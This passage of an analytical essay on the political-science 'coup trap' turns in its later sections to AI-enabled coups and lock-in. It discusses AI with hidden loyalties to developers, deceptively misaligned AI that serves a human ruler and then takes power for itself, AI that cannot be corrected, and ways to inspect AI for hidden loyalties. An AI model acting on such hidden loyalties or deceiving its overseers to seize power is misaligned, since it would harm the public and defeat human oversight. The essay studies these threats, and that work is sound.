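Their main case is Egypt's Free Officers, whose coup inspired few imitators at first. The group's leader, Gamal Abdel Nasser, became a hero across the region after he defied Britain and France in the Suez Crisis of 1956, and plots against other Arab monarchies then multiplied. Similar coups succeeded in Iraq in 1958 and in Yemen, Libya and Sudan between 1962 and 1969. Jordan and Saudi Arabia uncovered such plots in time to stop them, and Britain and the United States helped protect the monarchies.

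Powell and Ben Hammou argue in *Are coups really contagious?* (Good Authority, 2021) that tests usually allow too little time for a coup to spread, three years or less. This objection applies less to Miller and colleagues, who allowed up to ten years in some of their models, long enough to include Iraq. A better objection is that those models treat every successful coup alike, whether its leader became a regional hero or a prisoner. But if imitation can take seventeen years, as it did in Libya, almost any later coup could count as a copy, and the theory becomes hard to refute.

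Ben Hammou and Powell emphasize how little punishment coup leaders have faced in Africa's recent wave of coups. The African Union normally suspends a member state after a coup, but it did not suspend Zimbabwe in 2017 or Chad in 2021. Its rules bar coup leaders from standing in elections, yet coup leaders in Chad and Gabon have used elections to consolidate their rule without serious consequences.

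Singh agrees that punishment has weakened and that this matters. Western governments and the international organizations close to them condemned fewer than 30% of coups between 1975 and 1989, but at least one of them condemned every coup between 2005 and 2009. Coup attempts worldwide fell from an average of nine a year during the Cold War to 3.7 a year in the three decades after. Singh cites statistical work that credits part of this fall to the threat of sanctions. More recently, coup leaders have found other backers. Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates pledged $12 billion to Egypt's new rulers in the week after the 2013 coup.

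Even harsh sanctions can fail. After Mali's second coup, the West African bloc ECOWAS froze the government's assets and banned much of the country's trade. The junta persuaded many Malians that ECOWAS and France were to blame for the hardship, and in July 2022 the bloc lifted the sanctions without winning the concessions it wanted. ECOWAS threatened to use force after Niger's coup the following year, but the coup's leader, Abdourahamane Tchiani, stayed in power.

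The remaining disagreement is about whether weak punishment spreads coups or merely permits them. If Western governments go easy on juntas because they are competing with Russia and China for allies, coups become less risky in many countries at once. That is a common shock rather than contagion, which requires officers to learn from a particular case. If coups do spread by contagion, a firm response to Chad's takeover in April 2021 might have deterred the coup in Sudan six months later. Researchers could test this by comparing what happens abroad after punished and unpunished coups. Miller and colleagues found that failed coups in a region had no effect on later attempts, but they did not separate the plotters who went to prison from those who got off lightly.

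Foreign powers can also deter coups by protecting the government in office. In 1964 French troops reinstated Gabon's president after a coup, which reportedly discouraged plotters in other former French colonies. Russia may now be doing the same for military rulers. allAfrica's *All of Africa Today* (2026) reports that Moscow credited its own forces with helping to repel the August 2026 attempt in Niger, and ABC News' *Russia cements its role as Africa junta protector* (2026) describes this as part of a wider role protecting African juntas. A coup leader who faces little punishment for taking power and then gains a foreign protector may be hard to remove. *Guinée-Bissau : un an après le putsch* (Ndong, 2026) reports that Guinea-Bissau's junta was still in power a year after its November 2025 coup and had postponed the promised elections indefinitely.

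### Public opinion in neighbouring countries

Plotters are more likely to succeed if the public supports them, so a foreign coup might spread by making military rule more popular. Osaki and Shoji (2025), in *Media Reports of Coup d'etat and Democratic Attitude in Neighboring Countries*, found that a coup in Guinea made military rule less popular in neighbouring Mali and Liberia. Soldiers seized power in Guinea on 23 December 2008, hours after its president died. Interviewers for Afrobarometer, a large opinion survey, happened to be working in Mali and Liberia at the time. Osaki and Shoji compared 1,197 people interviewed in the days before the coup with 701 interviewed in the days after.

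Osaki and Shoji combined three questions, about democracy, elections and army rule, into a single index. Support for democracy was 0.228 standard deviations higher after the coup, enough to move a person from the median to the 59th percentile if opinions followed a bell curve. The effect was similar in both countries and had grown to about 0.3 standard deviations a week later. They suggest that the news made people more afraid of a coup at home. Because they have no direct measure of that fear, they rely mostly on ruling out other explanations, such as worry about the economy.

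Osaki and Shoji infer that plotters have less reason to attempt a coup just after one in a neighboring country. Nine days of interviews about one coup are weak support for this, especially as the respondents were ordinary citizens and not officers. Support for army rule can also rise over a longer period. In Benin, it rose from less than 11% in the survey round that ended in 2013 to 19% by 2021, and has since reached about a third. Ben Hammou and Powell link this rise to the popularity of the region's new military rulers, but frustration with Benin's own government could also have caused it.

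## What AI would change: repeated seizures or permanent rule

Every coup so far has needed willing soldiers or officials. An AI-enabled coup would need far fewer of them, which could remove some causes of the coup trap but could also make a ruler much harder to dislodge. No study appears to have applied coup-trap estimates to AI. *Here Are The Pathways*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, describes AI-enabled coups as a newly formulated threat with little empirical work behind it. Any link between the coup trap and AI-enabled coups is therefore an inference from research on human coups and arguments about AI systems that mostly do not exist yet.

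### Coups with few supporters

The fullest account of the threat is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote for Forethought, a research institute that studies AI strategy. The paper describes three dangers. The head of a government, army or AI company could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to that person. An AI system could also appear to serve the institution that uses it while being secretly loyal to someone else, such as an executive of the company that built it. Finally, a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and gain a large advantage over anyone who might stop them.

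All three dangers depend on AI far more capable than what existed in April 2025, when Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar published their report. They assume systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as strategy and cyber operations, and that can run robots able to replace soldiers. AI has advanced quickly since then, but no country has an army of such robots. Exclusive access to advanced AI is closer to reality. In 2026 Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too dangerous for general release and gave access to selected companies so they could strengthen their defences. This was a reasonable precaution, but it meant that a private company decided who could prepare for a new threat.

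Davidson told the podcaster Daniel Filan (2025), in *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, that mature democracies have resisted military coups well but have recently looked weaker against self-coups, citing Venezuela and, more recently, Hungary. A leader who tries to remove checks and balances must usually build a broad coalition and justify each step to it. With enough capable AI, the leader would need fewer of those people and could ignore more of their objections.

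### Early danger and lasting rule

The coup trap concerns the first years after a seizure of power, whereas lock-in requires the rulers' risk of losing power to be so low in the distant future that they may never lose it.

A low but constant hazard does not produce lock-in. If a ruling group and its chosen successors face a 1% risk of displacement every year, their chance of lasting a century is 0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times, or about 37%. Given enough time, somebody will certainly displace them. Now suppose the hazard is 20% in the first year and halves every year after that. The chance that no further seizure ever succeeds is

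*0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 65%*

The table adds a third case, in which the hazard also starts at 20% but falls more slowly, to 10% in the second year, 6.7% in the third and 5% in the fourth. All of these hazards are invented for illustration.

| Chance of no further successful seizure | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% a year | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 0% |
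| 20%, halving every year | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 20% divided by the number of the year | 54% | 34% | 22% | 0% |

Lock-in is possible only if the yearly hazards add up to a finite total. The total is 0.4 in the second row, but in the third row it grows without limit, though very slowly. The two rows are identical for the first two years and close in the third year, so we can learn very little about whether a ruler could stay forever from records of what happens soon after a coup. Collier and Hoeffler's probit curve would also give a finite total if someone extended it indefinitely, but that result comes from the formula, which they fitted to four decades of African data.

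A coup trap can also end in permanent rule. If every new group faces the halving hazard, there is a 65% chance that the first group rules permanently, about a 23% chance that the second does, and a 12% chance that a later one does. Repeated seizures would then affect which group ends up ruling permanently, but one eventually would.

### Why the first group might stay

In Svolik's model, a dictator is vulnerable as long as his allies can credibly threaten a coup. Forethought argues that AI could end that threat, because a ruler could use AI to replace even the supporters who helped him seize power. Strikes and civil disobedience would also lose much of their force if AI did the strikers' work. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one after many parts of society turned against it. He expects sufficiently powerful AI would let a ruler govern without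 their cooperation.

However, replacing allies with AI is itself a power grab, and allies who see it coming have a strong reason to act first. Their chance of stopping it depends on how quickly the ruler can replace them. In the earlier illustration of Svolik's model, a dictator needed three power grabs to become secure, and about a third of dictators fell along the way. If a single round of automation made the dictator equally secure, allies who noticed one grab in four would overthrow only 15% of dictators. If automation took a decade of public contracts and deployments, allies would have many more chances to react. The risk of a second coup might therefore be highest shortly before AI makes one impossible.

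AI surveillance would also help the ruler. A human secret police force has limited staff, and its officers may join a plot or ignore one. Loyal AI would do neither and could monitor far more people. This should reduce the number of plots that lead to an attempt, but it would not protect the ruler from whoever controls the surveillance system.

AI might even solve the succession problem, which can undo a dictator's work when he dies. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that digital systems could preserve a set of aims almost without error by storing many copies and checking them against each other. AI that understood those aims could apply them to new situations long after the ruler's death, possibly for millions of years. They argue that this is technically feasible but do not say that it is likely. It also requires an institution so dominant that no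 outside power can defeat it.

Michael Dickens goes further in the essay *By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy*. He argues that whoever controls artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than any human, could defeat the president, the legislature and the army, so democracy would survive only if the controller allowed it. He sees two possible exceptions. AI might progress slowly while control of it stays widely distributed, or the AI itself might protect democracy and refuse orders to end it. But an AI that nobody can order to abandon democracy is also one that nobody can correct if its makers got something wrong.

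*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that writers who fear lock-in underrate liberal institutions. It compares them to Karl Marx, who saw real trends toward concentrated wealth in the nineteenth century and wrongly concluded that they would end in crisis. Rockefeller and Carnegie gained enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Trade moved resources to other users, inventors found substitutes, and the American government broke up Standard Oil.

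This is a good argument against assuming that any early lead in AI will last. It applies much less to what happens after a coup, because a government that has just seized power illegally is unlikely to break up its own monopoly or hold an election it could lose. Goldstein and Salib themselves write that liberal institutions may need radical updating, for instance because AI voters would be easy to copy. Hadshar is less confident that the institutions will adapt in time. She points out in a podcast episode by Zershaaneh Qureshi that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speeds, and that vast AI workforces might get around them.

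### Why others might seize power next

AI might lead to repeated seizures because the obedience that makes it useful to a ruler would also help anyone trying to replace that ruler. A plotter in a human army has to win over many commanders, each of whom may refuse or report the plot. If one chain of command controls an army of obedient machines, anyone who captures that chain gets the whole army. Commenters in *AI-enabled coups*, a LessWrong discussion of the Forethought report, worry about hackers for this reason, and one notes that the danger depends on whether cyber attack or cyber defence has the advantage.

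A ruler could respond by dividing the machines among several suppliers and commands, as earlier rulers divided their soldiers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that democracies do something similar, with armies buying AI from several providers and no single person directing enough of it to stage a coup. But a dictator who coup-proofs this way gives up some of the personal control that made AI attractive, and whoever runs one of the rival forces becomes a possible challenger.

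A leader may also take over a state with AI that has hidden loyalties, meaning that it secretly serves one of its developers, a subordinate or a foreign government. The leader will have good reason to suspect this, having just seen how much can be done with AI. He could have the systems inspected, and methods for detecting hidden loyalties should improve along with AI. However, most of the people able to inspect the systems may work for the company that built them, and an AI inspector could have hidden loyalties of its own. Keeping some independent human experts would reduce this risk, but the leader would again depend on people who could turn against him.

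Rivals may also catch up with the first group, whose advantage comes partly from having better AI. Competitors have often reproduced new AI capabilities within months or a few years. But a leading project could extend its lead by buying more chips or lobbying for restrictions on competitors, and a project that controlled a state could impose those restrictions itself. The possibility of catching up is therefore a better reason to expect seizures by foreign rivals than by domestic ones, who would have to build advanced AI while the new regime was watching them.

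### Moving first

A group may stage a coup because it fears that another group will. One commenter in *AI-enabled coups* imagines leaders who respond to the danger by putting their own allies in charge of AI companies. Another objects that this is just "doing a coup before someone else does".

For example, suppose two officials share power, which each values at 70. Each would value sole power at 100, life under the other's rule at 10 and the result of a failed attempt at 0. An attempt succeeds 40% of the time, so it is worth 40. Waiting is worth 70 if the other official also waits and 10 if the other takes over. If *r* is the risk that the other takes over, waiting is worth

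*70 × (1 − r) + 10 × r = 70 − 60r*

which falls below 40 once *r* is above 50%. Both officials prefer sharing power to gambling, but each may gamble if the other seems likely to. Precautions can make this worse, because installing loyal people in an AI company looks much like preparing a coup.

The commenters answer that only one small group can win such a contest, so almost everyone does better by cooperating to prevent it. They are right, and this gives even ambitious people a reason to accept inspections and shared control, though it may not be enough if they cannot observe each other's preparations. The motive to pre-empt rivals is strongest before the first seizure. Afterwards the losers may be just as afraid, but the winner may have cut off their access to AI. A pre-emptive second coup would then come mainly from the winner's own partners, who might fear that he was about to replace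 them.

### A second seizure by the AI

The next to take power might be AI itself. AI is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend, and deceptively misaligned if it hides this. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar write that a coup using deceptively misaligned AI might succeed for a while, until the AI took power for itself.

Finnveden nevertheless argued in the LessWrong discussion that the remaining risk of an AI takeover would be much lower after a human had carried out an AI-enabled coup. A coup would end the race between AI developers in that country, although the international race might continue. It would also provide evidence about the AI systems, because they would have been capable of taking over a country and would have handed power to the person who gave the orders.

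Another commenter made three objections. Competition between countries could remain reckless. A misaligned AI might find it convenient to keep working through a human leader until it had gathered more power. And a world that had failed to prevent a coup, which almost nobody wants, would probably have neglected basic alignment work too. Finnveden replied that a country with a large lead in AI could probably end the international race soon afterwards, but admitted that a country in a close race could not. He also accepted that the human leader might be only a temporary figurehead, in which case people might disagree about whether to call it a human or an AI takeover.

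How much the handover proves depends on the second objection. Suppose there is a 50% chance before the coup that the AI is misaligned, and that an aligned AI would always hand over power. If a misaligned AI would do so only 10% of the time, seeing a handover cuts the chance of misalignment to about 9%. If it would do so 80% of the time, because a human leader is useful to it, the chance falls only to 44%. A patient AI has an obvious reason to wait, so the evidence seems weaker than Finnveden first suggested. Coup leaders would also probably cut corners. One participant expects them to deploy AI without proper safeguards and to follow AI-written plans they do not fully understand.

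Some people in the discussion concluded that if rule by a human dictator were only a tenth as bad as rule by a misaligned AI, and reliably prevented it, a human coup could be the lesser evil whenever the risk of an AI takeover was above 10%. Finnveden disagreed because he thinks human coups would mostly happen in worlds where neither kind of takeover was otherwise likely. An AI that obeys a coup leader would probably also have obeyed a lawful government.

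Conflict might also break out among the AI systems. Forethought estimates that companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030 if AI became as efficient as the human brain, and these copies might not all act together. Filan suggested that AI systems as varied as people would be harder to use in a coup. Davidson replied that a loyal minority could be enough if the rest did nothing, which is how many human coups have succeeded. Copies of one model are likely to have more in common than soldiers do. This protects a ruler from mutiny by a few of them, but it means that a single flaw or hidden loyalty could turn all of them against the ruler at once.

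### How far the human evidence applies

The coup-trap estimates come mostly from poorer countries with human armies, which are very unlike the United States and China, the countries that lead in AI. Coups are so rare in rich democracies that nobody can measure whether one there makes another more likely. Much of the evidence also excludes self-coups, which Davidson expects AI to make considerably more plausible. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the 23% yearly risk of a new plot from Collier and Hoeffler's model to a superpower after an AI-enabled coup.

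The causes of the trap are a better guide than its size, though AI would affect each of them differently. Soldiers may resent a ruler who took power illegally, but machines built to obey one person would not. If developers instead train AI to follow the law, as Davidson and his colleagues recommend, legitimacy could matter more, because a usurper might be unable to command the army. The AI would still have to judge which authority is lawful in a crisis, which Davidson's group admits is hard to specify in advance.

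Expectations would probably still matter, because a first AI-enabled coup would show everyone with access to similar systems that one can succeed. Ethnic divisions within the army would matter less if machines replaced the soldiers, though rivalries between agencies and companies could replace those between regiments. Lost income, a minor cause even in the data on past coups, should matter even less to a ruler whose economy runs on AI. A new ruler would still be insecure at first, because people would hold important positions until AI could replace them.

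### One country and the world

A ruler who is safe from domestic rivals can still lose a war. The conditions in *AGI and Lock-in* include uncontested power, which a regime that controls one country does not have if it faces equally advanced rivals. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think that a coup in the country with the best AI could eventually give its leaders control over the rest of the world. Dickens expects a single global dictatorship by default. A reply to *By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy* agrees that AI is likely to destroy liberal democracy but expresses doubt that a dictatorship would be global.

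If several powers remained, a coup in one could make coups in the others more likely. Their governments might respond by rushing AI into their armies and putting a few trusted people in control of it, the conditions Forethought warns about. Miller and colleagues' evidence against contagion is only partly reassuring, because they attribute the lack of contagion to the importance of particular units' loyalty. An AI-enabled coup would depend less on such loyalty and more on technology that many countries might share, so by the same reasoning it could be easier to copy.
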